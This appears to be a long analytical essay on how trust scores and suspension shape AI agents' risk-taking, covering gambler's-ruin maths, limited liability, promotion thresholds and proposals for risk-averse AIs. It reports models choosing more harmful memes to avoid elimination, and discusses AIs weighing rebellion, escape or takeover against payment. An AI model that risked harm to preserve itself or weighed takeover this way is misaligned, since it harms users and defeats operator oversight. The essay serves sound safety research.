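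In general, an agent that reaches zero once it has lost k more bets than it has won has a (q/p)ᵏ chance of eventual suspension if p is greater than q. If p is one-half or less, an agent that keeps betting will eventually be suspended, as *Gambler ruin random walks and brownian motions in reserves modeling* (2021) shows for the equivalent case of a gambler with no upper target.

If the agent stakes 5 points at a time instead of 1, its starting score covers only two losses. The chance of suspension rises to (2/3)², or about 44 percent, although the odds of each bet are the same.

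The gamble between gaining 3 points and losing 4 needs a more general formula, such as the one in *Gambler's ruin probability* (2012). An agent that starts with 10 points and always takes this gamble has more than a two-thirds chance of eventually being suspended. If it starts with 50 points, the chance is about 18 percent. An agent that always takes the sure point is never suspended. The paper's example is a game that costs $3 to enter and pays $3.01 on average. A player who starts with $100 still has a 52 percent chance of ruin, because the average gain of one cent is tiny compared with the swings from game to game.

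### What suspension has to cost

High stakes also earn points faster. In the even-stakes example, an agent that bets 5 points at a time gains an average of 1 point per bet, compared with 0.2 for an agent that bets 1. If we count suspended agents as having zero points, the high-stakes agent averages about 70 points after 100 bets and the low-stakes agent about 30. The higher average comes from the 56 percent of high-stakes agents that survive, which average about 126 points.

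An agent that cared only about its average score after 100 bets would therefore choose the high stakes and accept a 44 percent chance of suspension. Low stakes become the better choice only if suspension is as bad for the agent as losing about 95 points beyond those it has already lost. Whether it is that bad depends on how much more work the agent expects to do.

Designers can try to make the loss from suspension large enough to deter unsafe actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) gives the penalty needed when an agent that enters an unsafe state stays there forever and receives −C at every step. An agent that maximises its discounted reward will prefer safe actions if C is greater than (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max, where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest rewards for a step. γ is the weight the agent gives a reward one step later, relative to the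 same reward now, and H is the largest number of steps an unsafe action can take to lead to an unsafe state.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.99, the penalty C must be greater than about 0.11 if an unsafe action leads to an unsafe state within 10 steps, and about 1.73 if that can take 100. A later penalty has to be larger because the agent discounts it more. The proof assumes that an unsafe action always leads to an unsafe state, so these penalties may be far too small for an action that does so only 1 percent of the time.

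The threat of suspension doesn't always make an agent careful, either. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents Under Resource Constraints* (2025) studies agents whose work ends when their resources run out, and finds that this can make them risk-averse or risk-seeking.

### What designers can infer

A linear penalty deters a risk-seeking agent only by lowering its average score and by bringing it closer to suspension. A designer can strengthen both effects by deducting more points or by catching violations more often. Becker's analysis suggests that catching more violations works better on such an agent.

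Suppose a forbidden shortcut gives the agent with 300 points a 1 percent chance of losing 100. This lowers the value of its score from 90,000 to 89,500. The operator can double the average deduction either by catching the agent twice as often or by deducting 200 points. Catching it twice as often lowers the value to 89,000, while the larger deduction lowers it only to 89,200. For a risk-neutral agent, the two changes would have the same effect.

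Becker cites studies of seven serious crimes in the United States which found that the probability of conviction usually had a larger effect than the severity of punishment. He took this as a sign that offenders like risk. The inference is weaker if conviction also takes away what the offender gained from the crime, because a higher chance of conviction would then have a larger effect than a more severe punishment even on a risk-neutral offender.

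Neither deterrent works well against rare catastrophes. Suppose a risky action earns 2 points but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing 1,000 units of harm. Under a linear penalty of 1 point per unit, it earns 1 point on average, the same as a safe action that always earns 1. After 100 actions, an agent that always takes the risky action has about a 90 percent chance of having caused no harm. In that case it would have 200 points to the safe agent's 100, so the operator would probably give it more permissions.

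Adding the scaled quadratic penalty from earlier would raise the average deduction for the risky action from 1 point to 11, far more than the action earns. The penalty works only if the agent has enough points to lose, and here the full deduction would be 11,000. For harms that large, a designer would do better to block the action outright, as Microsoft's toolkit does for agents below a threshold, than to rely on a deduction.

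## When does the same score make risk-taking the better choice?

A trust score makes risk-taking the better choice when an agent can gain more from a good result than it can lose from a bad one. An agent close to suspension is often in this position because it can only lose the few points it has left. The same is often true of an agent that is about to stop working or that needs a few more points for a promotion. Even without a preference for risk itself, each of these agents may accept a gamble that it would refuse with a higher score or more time.

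### Limited liability

Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues study the effect of a floor in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents Under Resource Constraints*. In their model, an agent starts with a budget of points, which we can treat as its trust score. Each action adds or deducts points, and the run ends permanently if the budget reaches zero. The agent is risk-neutral and tries to maximize its points over a fixed number of rounds.

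Because the score can't fall below zero, the agent can't lose more points than it has. If it has b points and an outcome would change its score by R without the floor, the actual change is max(−b, R), which the paper calls the clipped reward. An agent with 10 points loses 10 points whether the deduction is 10, 100 or 1,000. This is a form of limited liability, like the protection shareholders have when a company goes bankrupt. They lose their investment but don't have to pay the company's debts.

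The paper's example is an AI assistant whose score depends on how satisfied its user is. The score rises by 10 points if the user is satisfied and by 1 if the user is neutral. It falls by 20 if the user is dissatisfied and by 100 if the user is very dissatisfied. If the total reaches zero, the user ends the conversation. The assistant can ask vaguely for more detail, give a moderate answer, or give an extremely detailed one.

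| Answer | Possible outcomes | Average reward without a floor | Average reward with 10 points left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | Neutral for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate | 90% satisfied, 10% dissatisfied | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme | 95% satisfied, 5% very dissatisfied | 4.5 | 9 |

With 10 points and one round left, the assistant should choose the extreme answer, because the floor reduces its loss by 90 points if that answer fails but by only 10 if a moderate answer fails. The harm behind those 90 points still happens, and Jarne Ornia and colleagues point out that the human may have to bear it after the agent has stopped.

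With one round left, the extreme answer is the best choice at any score below 50, even if the assistant isn't close to suspension. At 40 points, for example, an ordinary failure would still leave the assistant with 20. The extreme answer earns 9.5 − 0.05 × 40 = 7.5 points on average, compared with 7 for the moderate answer, because the 100-point deduction can take only the 40 points the assistant has.

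The score's floor at zero explains why a risk-neutral agent acts this way. If we plot the agent's actual score against the score it would have had without the floor, the line is flat below zero and rises steadily above it. This makes the graph convex, like the value curve of a risk-seeking agent. A gamble that could put the score on either side of zero without the floor therefore has a higher average score with the floor.

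### How the number of remaining rounds matters

When more rounds remain, suspension also costs the agent everything it could have earned in them. Jarne Ornia and colleagues express this by splitting the value of a score b with n rounds left into two parts:

Vₙ(b) = average of max(−b, R) + average of Vₙ₋₁(new score)

A score of zero has no future value, so the agent has a reason to stay active. But limited liability raises the immediate reward from a gamble. Gambling is the better choice when this gain is larger than the future value the agent expects to lose by taking the risk.

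It can take many rounds for the safer answer to become the better choice. In the paper's assistant example, the agent stops choosing the extreme answer somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds. A rough calculation shows why it takes so many. Suppose the assistant has 10 points. A successful extreme answer takes it to 20 points in one round, while vague answers take ten rounds. In the nine extra rounds, the assistant could have earned about 7 points per round, or about 63 in total.

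With 200 rounds left, the conversation is worth about 1,400 points to the assistant, so a 5 percent chance of ending it is an expected loss of about 70 points, and the vague answer is slightly better. With 100 rounds left, the expected loss is only about 35 points, and the extreme answer is better.

An agent can therefore be reckless at a low score even if it expects to do dozens more tasks. It has still less reason for caution if it knows that its operator will replace it next week. (An agent with a high score may also be tempted to give up a good reputation for one large gain near the end.)

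The threat of suspension also stops deterring an agent that can't avoid suspension. *The Survival Bandit Problem* (2022), whose framework Jarne Ornia and colleagues extend, notes that if every available action leads to certain ruin in the long run, every strategy does too. A decaying trust score could create this situation by accident. Suppose an agent has 20 points, loses 5 a week to decay, and earns only 3 a week from safe work. It has about ten weeks left if it stays careful, and a gamble may be its only way to last longer.

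### The four theoretical results

Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove a lemma and three theorems about agents that plan perfectly and know the probability of every outcome. Lemma 1 states that an agent with a high enough score for the number of rounds left chooses the action with the highest average reward, regardless of its chance of survival. The score needed falls as the end approaches. The proof uses a score so high that the agent would survive even the worst outcome in every remaining round. In the assistant example, any score above 500 points would be enough with five rounds left, though a much lower score may be enough in practice.

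Theorem 1 gives a condition under which an agent with a low score chooses whichever action is most likely to survive the next round. That action's advantage in survival probability has to be at least

(ε + v_max − v_min)/v_max

where ε is the immediate reward the agent gives up, and v_max and v_min are the highest and lowest values that the remaining rounds could have for a surviving agent. Suppose the agent gives up 8 points and the remaining rounds are worth between 950 and 1,000. The safer action then needs an advantage of 5.8 percentage points. If the remaining rounds are worth between 9,950 and 10,000, it needs only 0.58. A long future therefore favours caution most when a surviving agent can recover quickly from a low score.

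Theorem 2 concerns survival to the end, not just through the next round. The agent chooses the action most likely to keep it alive to the end if that action's advantage in survival probability, multiplied by the current score, is at least as large as the return the agent gives up. The calculation weights each return by the probability that the agent survives to collect it.

Theorem 3 describes the opposite behaviour. When its score is low enough and few enough rounds are left, the agent chooses the action with the highest "optimistic reward". This reward weights each good outcome by its probability and ignores the bad ones, so it is 1 for the vague answer, 9 for the moderate one and 9.5 for the extreme one.

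The theorem is a poor guide to the score at which the assistant starts gambling. In the last round, its condition requires the extreme answer's lead in optimistic reward to be at least as large as the current score. That lead is 0.5, so the theorem guarantees that the assistant will choose the extreme answer only when the score is half a point or less. The direct calculation above shows that the extreme answer is the best choice at any score up to 50 points.

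The paper also defines risk attitudes in its own way, calling an agent risk-seeking if it chooses the highest optimistic reward and risk-averse if it chooses the best chance of survival. It notes that the usual definitions are based on the shape of a utility curve instead. Under the paper's definitions, both labels can fit the same choice. At 10 points, the extreme answer has the highest optimistic reward, and its 95 percent chance of survival is better than the moderate answer's 90 percent. An assistant choosing only between those two would be both "risk-seeking" and "risk-averse" if it picked the extreme one.

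One sentence in the paper links both large budgets and long horizons to risk aversion. The part about budgets seems to be a mistake, because under Lemma 1 a large enough budget makes an agent ignore its chance of survival. The description in the paper's discussion fits the proofs better: agents with few resources are cautious when many rounds remain and take risks when few remain. Jarne Ornia and colleagues found the same pattern when they solved a randomly generated problem with ten actions and rewards from −20 to 20, so it doesn't depend on the numbers in the assistant example.

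### Why a heavier penalty doesn't help

A designer who saw the assistant choose the extreme answer might raise the penalty for a very dissatisfied user from 100 points to 1,000. Without a floor, this would lower the extreme answer's average reward from 4.5 to −40.5. But an assistant with 10 points would still lose only 10, so its average reward would still be 9 and it would make the same choice. The penalty has the least effect on the agents with the lowest scores, which the operator trusts least.

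Jarne Ornia and colleagues ask whether the designer could prevent a bad outcome by changing the points for other outcomes. Their Proposition 1 shows that this always works if the agent has an alternative action that shares no possible outcomes with the harmful one, because the designer can keep raising the reward for the alternative's outcomes until the agent prefers it. Without such an alternative, they can't guarantee a solution.

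In the example, only the vague answer qualifies. The moderate and extreme answers can both satisfy the user, and a bigger reward for satisfaction would favour the extreme answer, which satisfies users more often. So the designer would have to raise the reward for a neutral user from 1 point to more than 9. The assistant would then stop giving extreme answers, but it would ask for more detail instead of helping.

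A lighter penalty for mild failures can sometimes do better. With a 20-point penalty, the assistant loses everything whenever a user is dissatisfied, so it has no reason to prefer a mild failure to a severe one. The moderate answer is worth 9 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 points, and the extreme answer is worth 9.5 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5. If the designer cuts the penalty for mild dissatisfaction from 20 points to 4, the moderate answer is worth 8.6 and the assistant chooses it. This doesn't work if the original penalty is 10 points, because even removing the penalty for mild dissatisfaction would only make the two answers equal.

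These difficulties depend partly on the assumption that the designer sees the outcome but not the action. An operator who can see the action can penalize it directly. Suppose the operator deducts 2 points for every extreme answer, whatever the user thinks of it. For an agent with 10 points, the extreme answer is now worth 0.95 × 8 − 0.05 × 10 = 7.1, less than the 8 points for the moderate answer. This small deduction works where a huge penalty failed because the agent loses the 2 points even when the extreme answer succeeds.

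Another approach is to change the agent's objective. *Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods* (2024) describes an agent whose objective combines expected reward with a separate weight on avoiding ruin. This would make our assistant more careful about suspension, but not necessarily about harm. If suspension carried an extra penalty of K points, the moderate answer would be worth 8 − 0.1K and the extreme answer 9 − 0.05K. The extreme answer would beat the moderate one at any K, since it leads to suspension less often. Once K exceeded 160, the assistant would switch to the vague answer.

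The operator could also lengthen the agent's horizon, for example by letting a successor inherit its score. Jarne Ornia and colleagues estimate that the number of extra rounds needed to make a safer action the best choice is roughly proportional to the agent's current expected reward divided by the safer action's survival advantage. In the rough calculation above, a 5 percent risk of suspension requires about 180 rounds, so a 2.5 percent risk would require about 360. A longer horizon is therefore least useful against the small risks that an agent takes most readily, and letting a successor inherit the score has no effect if the agent doesn't care about its successor.

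### Do language models gamble when they have little to lose?

Jarne Ornia and colleagues tested five language models on a simple version of the problem. A player starts with $1 and chooses between two coins in each round. The silver coin always pays $1. The gold coin has an even chance of paying $10 or costing $10. The game ends early if the player runs out of money. The table shows how much a player can expect to finish with after each first choice, assuming that it plays perfectly afterwards and can't lose more than it has.

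| Rounds | Gold coin first | Silver coin first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.50 | $2.00 |
| 2 | $6.00 | $6.00 |
| 3 | $6.88 | $6.50 |
| 10 | $10.00 | $11.00 |

The researchers told five models to maximise expected returns and asked for their first choice in games of three and ten rounds. OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet are reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. In the short game, all three chose gold when allowed as much computation as they needed, but silver when told to answer quickly and intuitively. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are not reasoning models, chose silver in the short game even when allowed as much computation as they needed. All five chose silver in the long game.

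This fits the idea that exploiting limited liability takes good planning, which would mean that more capable agents do it more often. But the evidence is thin. The paper prints one answer from each model to each prompt and doesn't claim statistical significance, and all five models date from 2025 or earlier.

The prompt is also ambiguous about whether a player with $1 who loses the gold flip, and must "pay up" $10, still owes the other $9. If the debt counts, silver is the right choice in every game, so the models that chose it may have read the rules differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro treated the player's balance as stopping at zero in the short game but counted the full $10 loss in the long game. Its answer to the long game was right, but its reasoning ignored limited liability.

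Other experiments have had mixed results. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six models play no-limit Texas hold'em poker. Players normally started with 1,000 chips. To see how a model behaved with less to lose, the researchers cut one player's starting chips to 500 or 100 and kept the others at 1,000. They ran each condition ten times, with 100 hands per run.

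Most models became more cautious and entered fewer hands. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 still entered many hands but raised less often when it had 100 chips, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed. Rong and colleagues conclude that the models had no uniform "last-stand" response.

Poker is not a close match for a trust score, though. A player with 100 chips can lose only 100, but it can also win no more than 100 from each opponent. Limited liability encourages gambling when it caps losses but not gains. The prompt also gave the models only the current state of the game, not the number of hands left, so the experiment couldn't show whether they gamble more as the end approaches.

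Language models may also be much worse at long-term planning than the theory assumes. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), a benchmark in which agents manage a simulated company's resources, the company survived to the end in only 16 percent of trials, and five of the 11 models never got it that far. Human experts always did. GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B stayed passive until the company ran out of cash. An operator who saw only the bankruptcies might wrongly blame these two models' failures on reckless gambling.

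### Promotion bars

An agent whose score is well above the floor can also have reason to gamble if it must reach a certain score to gain something valuable. In the database example from the beginning, an agent with 710 points rehearsed the change because a failure would have taken it below 700. Suppose the same agent has 692 points. The rehearsal would take it only to 694, so it could expect 20 tasks next month. The live change has a 90 percent chance of taking it to 702, so it could expect 47. The agent's options and the scoring rule are the same as before, but its score is now below the threshold, so it should make the live change.

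A promotion bar can make a gamble attractive even when it loses points on average. Suppose an agent has 75 points and one action left before its last review, where it needs 80 for a promotion. A safe action always earns 2 points. A risky action has a 40 percent chance of earning 6 points and a 60 percent chance of losing 10, so it loses 3.6 on average. The safe action leaves the agent at 77, short of promotion, while the risky action gives it a 40 percent chance of reaching 81. The risky action leaves the agent 5.6 points worse off on average than the safe one, so it is worthwhile if the agent values the promotion at more than 14 points.

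This incentive affects only some agents. At 78 points, the safe action is enough to reach the bar, and below 74, neither action is enough. So an agent with 77 points should gamble while an equally reliable agent with 78 should be careful. An agent with more time may not need to gamble, since with 75 points and three actions left it could reach 81 safely. We should expect gambling among agents slightly below a bar and shortly before a review.

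A designer can weaken the incentive by making permissions increase gradually. Suppose each point between 70 and 80 gives the agent another tenth of the promotion. The safe action then takes the agent from half of the promotion to seven-tenths. The risky action gives it all of the promotion 40 percent of the time and none of it otherwise. That averages four-tenths, so the agent should choose the safe action. Some permissions are hard to divide this way, but more frequent reviews would also help, because an agent that can try again soon has less reason to gamble now.

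*MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models as investors who chose memes to post in online communities and earned "karma" from the response. Some memes were harmful, for example because they contained slurs or false claims about public figures. In one of the two conditions, the models had to earn enough karma to avoid elimination from the game. The prompts in both conditions included a warning that moderators might remove harmful memes.

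Every model chose harmful memes more often when it faced elimination, by an average of 14.83 percentage points. GPT-5.1's rate rose from 39 to 61 percent. Choosing harmful memes was a gamble because they earned the most karma in 70 percent of events if the community was sympathetic, but moderators removed 30 percent of them. Return on investment fell under pressure for six of the ten models, including GPT-5.1, whose return fell by more than four-fifths.

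Sakib and colleagues identify the elimination rule as the main cause, more than the reward or the threatening language. But the models don't seem to have calculated whether they needed to gamble to meet the target. An agent doing that would gamble more when it fell behind and less when it was safely ahead. These models chose harmful memes at a high rate from the first round and showed no clear trend afterwards. Self-preservation also can't easily explain why the rate of harmful choices rose by another 9.1 points on average when three of the models advised a client instead of investing for themselves.

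### Mutual-fund tournaments

Economists have looked for the same behaviour in mutual funds. According to *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (2024), new investments tend to go to the funds that perform best in a calendar year. A fund that is already far behind has little more to lose from a poor finish but could attract a lot of money with a very good one, so its manager may want to take more risk in the second half of the year.

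*Of Tournaments and Temptations* (Brown, Harlow and Starks, 1996) tested this on 334 growth-oriented funds from 1976 to 1991, comparing how much each fund's returns varied before and after mid-year. Funds that were losing at mid-year tended to increase their volatility more than funds that were winning. The effect became stronger as the industry grew and investors paid more attention to performance, as we would expect if the prize was driving it.

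However, this finding may be a statistical illusion. Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, repeated the comparison with daily returns, which measure volatility much more precisely than monthly ones, and the difference between losing and winning funds disappeared. He traced the earlier result to autocorrelation, meaning that a fund's return on one day is related to its return on the next. If good days tend to follow good days, and bad days follow bad ones, monthly returns vary more even though daily returns do not. A change in this tendency during the year can look like a decision to take more risk. Goriaev, Nijman and Werker (2005) also found no tournament behaviour after allowing for correlations in the returns.

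Kempf and Ruenzi, in *Tournaments in Mutual Fund Families*, found that fund managers adjust their risk according to their position among the funds run by the same company, but that the direction of the adjustment depends on the competitive situation. Ma, Tang and Wang (2024), in *Managerial Incentives in the Mutual Fund Industry*, list managers' careers and contract terms as incentives alongside the flow of new money. A manager who is behind might gamble to attract investors, or avoid gambling for fear of losing the job.

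The fund data therefore don't settle how strongly people respond to a bar, and they are even weaker evidence about AI agents. An operator could test this more directly by comparing how agents just below and just above a promotion bar act, and checking whether any difference grows before a review. Busse's result suggests using records of individual actions for this comparison instead of monthly changes in the score.

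## Is caution for the sake of a score the same as being risk-averse?

Caution for the sake of a score differs from risk aversion, although the two can lead to identical choices while the score matters. The choices differ when the operator changes what an agent gets for its score.

The database agent with 710 points expects 50 tasks next month if its score stays above 700 and 20 if it falls below. It is risk-neutral about tasks and rehearses the change only because of the threshold. Suppose a second agent has the same score and options, but values every doubling of its tasks equally, so going from 10 tasks to 20 is as good as going from 50 to 100. Its value curve is the logarithm of the number of tasks, which is concave, so this agent is risk-averse about tasks themselves. It also rehearses the change, and an operator who saw only the two agents' records couldn't tell them apart.

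The operator could tell the risk-neutral agent from the risk-averse one by replacing the threshold with a steady rate, such as one task for every point above 660. A rehearsal then leads to 52 tasks. The live change leads to 60 tasks nine times in ten and 10 otherwise, or 55 on average, so the risk-neutral agent now makes the change live. The risk-averse agent still rehearses, because it values the gamble the same as about 50.2 guaranteed tasks, which is less than 52. The table shows the certainty equivalent of the risky option, in tasks, under this arrangement and three others.

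| Arrangement | Safe option | Risky option, for the risk-neutral agent | Risky option, for the risk-averse agent | Which agent plays safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks above 700 points, 20 below | 50 | 47 | 45.6 | Both |
| One task per point above 660 | 52 | 55 | 50.2 | Only the risk-averse one |
| 50 tasks whatever the score | 50 | 50 | 50 | Neither has a reason to |
| 40 tasks for certain, or an even chance of 100 or 10, with no effect on the score | 40 | 55 | 31.6 | Only the risk-averse one |

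A test that makes the score worthless can't distinguish these two agents, because it removes the risk along with the incentive. Both would choose whichever method is quicker. An agent that still rehearsed would probably be doing so out of habit or because it cared about something else at stake, such as the customer's records.

The test works only if the agent knows about the new arrangement and believes it. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently from usual.

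Training can make a language model cautious even without a trust score. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 models and found that tuning them to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more risk-averse. A 10 percent increase in a model's ethics score reduced its appetite for risk by 2 to 8 percent, and the caution persisted despite prompting. An operator who gave such a model a trust score might wrongly credit the score for the model's caution.

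### How much of the caution comes from the score

Economists measure risk aversion with the Arrow–Pratt coefficient, named after Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt. For a value curve u(x), it is

A(x) = −u″(x)/u′(x)

This is the ratio of curvature to slope that we used earlier to estimate how many points an agent would give up to avoid a small gamble. It is zero for a straight line, positive for a concave curve and negative for a convex one.

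The coefficient lets us split an agent's caution about points into two parts. Let t(s) be the number of tasks an agent gets with a score of s, and u(t) the value it places on t tasks. The value of the score is then V(s) = u(t(s)), and differentiating twice gives

A_V(s) = A_u(t) × t′(s) − t″(s)/t′(s)

The part with A_u is terminal because it comes from the agent's own attitude to tasks, while the rest is instrumental because it comes from how the operator converts points into tasks.

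Suppose t(s) = 10√s and an agent has 64 points, which give it 80 tasks. The instrumental part is 1/(2 × 64), or about 0.0078, which is the whole coefficient for an agent that is risk-neutral about tasks. For the agent with the logarithmic curve, the terminal part is (1/80) × 0.625, also about 0.0078, so half of its caution is instrumental. Now suppose the operator gives 1.25 tasks for every point, so that 64 points still give 80 tasks. The risk-neutral agent loses all its caution about small gambles. The other agent is exactly as cautious as before. Each point now changes its number of tasks by twice as much, so the terminal part doubles and makes up for the lost instrumental part.

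The formula needs a smooth conversion. Where permissions come in steps, we have to compare the options directly, as in the table.

### Disliking spread when value is linear

Both agents in the table follow expected utility theory. They multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results, so an agent with a straight value curve must be risk-neutral. In rank-dependent utility theory, which *Risk-Averse AIs* credits to John Quiggin and Lara Buchak, an agent can dislike spread in outcomes even if its value curve is straight.

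Such an agent gives extra weight to the worse outcomes. If a gamble has two outcomes and the better one has probability p, its worth is

value of the worse outcome + r(p) × (value of the better outcome − value of the worse outcome)

In expected utility theory, r(p) is p. If r(p) = p² instead, an even chance of 100 tasks or none is worth only 25 tasks. Under the steady rate of one task per point, the live change is worth 10 + 0.81 × 50 = 50.5 tasks, so this agent also rehearses. A designer who makes every point equally valuable may therefore still get a risk-averse agent.

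Small gambles can show whether the caution comes from the value curve or from the weighting. For an agent with 50 tasks and a logarithmic curve, an even chance of gaining or losing one task is about as bad as a sure loss of 0.01 of a task. For the agent with r(p) = p², it is as bad as a sure loss of half a task. If the stakes are ten times smaller, the first loss becomes about 100 times smaller, but the second only ten times smaller. A risk-weighting agent can therefore be careful about everyday decisions that an agent with a smooth curve would treat almost neutrally.

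### Samuelson's bet

The economist Paul Samuelson offered a colleague a bet with even chances of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague turned down a single bet but said he would accept 100 of them. He would win $5,000 on average over 100 bets, and the chance of losing money overall is only about 1 in 2,300.

Samuelson argued that this was a mistake for anyone who would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth they might reach along the way. After 99 bets, such a person would refuse the last one whatever the earlier results, so they must prefer 99 bets to 100. By the same reasoning, they must prefer 98 to 99, and so on down to none.

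The proof depends on the condition about wealth. A person with a logarithmic value curve refuses the single bet when they have less than $200 and accepts it when they have more. Winning early bets can therefore change their answer to later ones, so the proof doesn't apply to them.

A long series of scored decisions can remove an agent's reason for caution in a similar way. Suppose an agent with 750 points can take the same bet in points, and will lose important permissions if it has fewer than 700 at its next review. If the review follows a single bet, the agent has a 50 percent chance of losing them. If the review follows 100 bets, and the agent can keep working in the meantime, the chance is again about 1 in 2,300, assuming the scale has no ceiling or floor. An agent that is cautious only to keep its permissions may therefore refuse the single bet and accept the series, without making the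 mistake Samuelson described.

Suspension limits this effect, because an agent has to avoid being suspended during the early bets to benefit from the later ones. If the operator suspends agents when their score reaches zero, an agent that starts with 100 points and keeps taking the bet has a 62 percent chance of eventually being suspended. The chance is 9 percent if it starts with 500 points and 0.8 percent if it starts with 1,000.

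*Risk-Averse AIs* cites Johanna Thoma, among other philosophers, on a broader version of this argument. If they face a choice enough times, and the outcomes are independent, many risk-averse agents would rather be risk-neutral every time than cautious every time. The same reasoning may apply to many copies of one model that each face the choice once, if they care about the combined result. A risk-averse AI that noticed this might start acting as if it were risk-neutral.

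### Constant absolute risk aversion

*Risk-Averse AIs*, by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill (Forethought, June 2026), advocates a kind of risk aversion that survives this argument. They worry that an AI with goals its developers didn't intend might try to take over the world, so they propose paying AIs to cooperate and letting them spend the money as they like, subject to some vetting. But an AI that is risk-neutral in resources and has a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe would cooperate only if offered more than half of it. Thornley and MacAskill therefore suggest training AIs to value extra resources less the more they have.

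They recommend constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA, which has the value curve

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here, w is the AI's wealth, including the present value of its future payments, and α is its Arrow–Pratt coefficient, which is the same at every level of wealth. The curve never rises above 1, so even unlimited resources have a limited value.

In their main example, α is 0.01 per dollar. Rebellion has a 50 percent chance of bringing unlimited resources and otherwise leaves the AI with nothing, so its expected value is 0.50. Cooperation brings a payment of x dollars, but the AI thinks there is only a 51 percent chance that humans will keep their promise. It prefers to cooperate if

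0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.50

which requires x to be more than 100 × ln(51), or about $393. The AI therefore prefers a 51 percent chance of $394 to a 50 percent chance of everything. With a discount rate of 10 percent a year, that is worth about 10 cents a day.

The payment needed depends heavily on how much the AI trusts that it will be paid. If it were 90 percent sure, about $81 would be enough, but if it were only 50 percent sure, no amount would be enough. The proposal can't restrain an AI that is almost certain it would win. Even with a guaranteed $800, an AI with this curve would still rebel if it put its chance of success above 99.97 percent. Thornley and MacAskill accept this limit and hope that earlier, weaker AIs can help make later ones safe.

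The risk-aversion coefficient, α, has a wide margin for error. With a coefficient of 0.000001, an AI would be nearly risk-neutral about gambles of $1,000, and the payment in the example would rise to about $3.94 million, which might still be affordable. Too high a coefficient is also dangerous, because the AI might prefer a 99 percent chance of stealing $10 to waiting for a 51 percent chance of $394.

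A CARA agent with α = 0.01 refuses Samuelson's bet at every level of wealth, so it also refuses any number of such bets. It would pay about $3,550 to avoid a series of 100, even though the series wins $5,000 on average. Unlike rank-dependent theory, CARA satisfies the standard axioms of expected utility, so a CARA agent is immune to the usual "money pumps", sequences of trades that leave an agent certainly worse off. Thornley and MacAskill conclude that a sophisticated AI would have little reason to abandon these preferences, even if they look strange to us.

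### Why not pay in points?

A trust score costs much less to provide than money, and the operator controls it completely. But an agent that dislikes losing points may still be risk-neutral about everything else.

Suppose an agent values s points at 1 − e^(−0.01s), and also values each unit of computing power outside the operator's control at 0.001, with no upper limit. With 500 points, it would refuse a gamble with a 90 percent chance of doubling its score and a 10 percent chance of losing it all, because the possible loss lowers its expected value by 0.099 and the possible gain raises it by only 0.006. If the gamble instead offered a 90 percent chance of 200 units of outside computing power, with the same 10 percent risk to its score, the possible gain would raise its expected value by 0.18, and the agent would accept. An operator who had tested it only with points would have thought it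 extremely cautious.

Thornley and MacAskill conjecture that training on real resources is more likely to change an AI's final values. Suppose an AI wants only paperclips, is risk-neutral about them, and can turn each extra dollar into the same number of paperclips. If it understands this and acts rationally, it must be risk-neutral about dollars. Training it to be risk-averse about dollars must therefore change its values, give it false beliefs about what dollars can buy, or make it irrational. False beliefs and irrationality would hurt its performance elsewhere in training, so they expect its values to change.

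The conjecture is weaker if the AI doesn't convert dollars into paperclips at a constant rate. An AI that could buy many paperclips with its first few hundred dollars, and hardly any after that, could be risk-averse about dollars without changing its values. Its caution would be instrumental, and it might disappear when it was most needed if taking over a factory would let the AI turn every further dollar into paperclips at the original rate.

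Trust scores lie somewhere between points and money. A score that an agent can exchange for computing time or a choice of tasks is useful for many goals, as a wage is. But the operator decides what the agent can exchange it for, and the agent can't use a good record to gain independence from the operator.

### An earlier version of the idea

Carl Shulman and Anna Salamon proposed using risk aversion this way in a 2011 talk at a conference on artificial general intelligence. MIRI (2014), the research institute where both had worked, released the transcript. In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, Salamon describes an AI in a box with an 80 percent chance of escaping and taking over the universe. If it cooperates, it gets a much smaller reward with a higher probability. It should try to escape only if it values the universe enough more than the reward to outweigh the lower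 probability.

Shulman claims in *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique* that AIs with many different goals would be risk-averse about resources, with a narrow class of exceptions. If he is right, developers would get some of this caution without training for it.

In Salamon's example, whether an AI is risk-averse depends on how much its goal requires. Suppose an AI wants copies of a particular genome, up to some maximum number. If a trillionth of the universe is enough to make them all, the AI prefers that trillionth for certain to a 10 percent chance of the whole universe. If it needs the whole universe to reach the maximum, it prefers the gamble. If the maximum is far larger, the AI may bet everything on a tiny chance that unknown physics offers vastly more resources. Salamon suggests that this AI could also be fairly risk-averse, because having more of the universe wouldn't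 let it do proportionally more physics experiments. That step is speculative, and an AI that needs exactly the whole universe would still be an exception.

Salamon said the approach is limited by whether humans keep their promises and by how powerful the AI is, the same two limits that Thornley and MacAskill discuss. She thought it was worth investigating but that humanity shouldn't rely on it.

### Objections to risk-averse AIs

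Thornley and MacAskill argue that an AI can be averse to risking its own resources without being averse to risking its employer's. A risk-averse AI could therefore still be useful for work that requires taking risks, such as running a company or doing research. Hedge funds already pay risk-averse traders in ways that encourage them to be closer to risk-neutral with the fund's money.

The payments have to rise faster than the profits. Suppose an AI with α at 0.01 earns $29 if its client makes $50,000, $69 if the client makes $100,000, and nothing if the client makes nothing. It values these payments at 0.25, 0.50 and 0, so it is indifferent between a certain profit of $50,000 and an even chance of $100,000 or nothing. An operator could adjust a scoring rule in the same way to cancel out an agent's caution, but would need to know how the agent valued its score.

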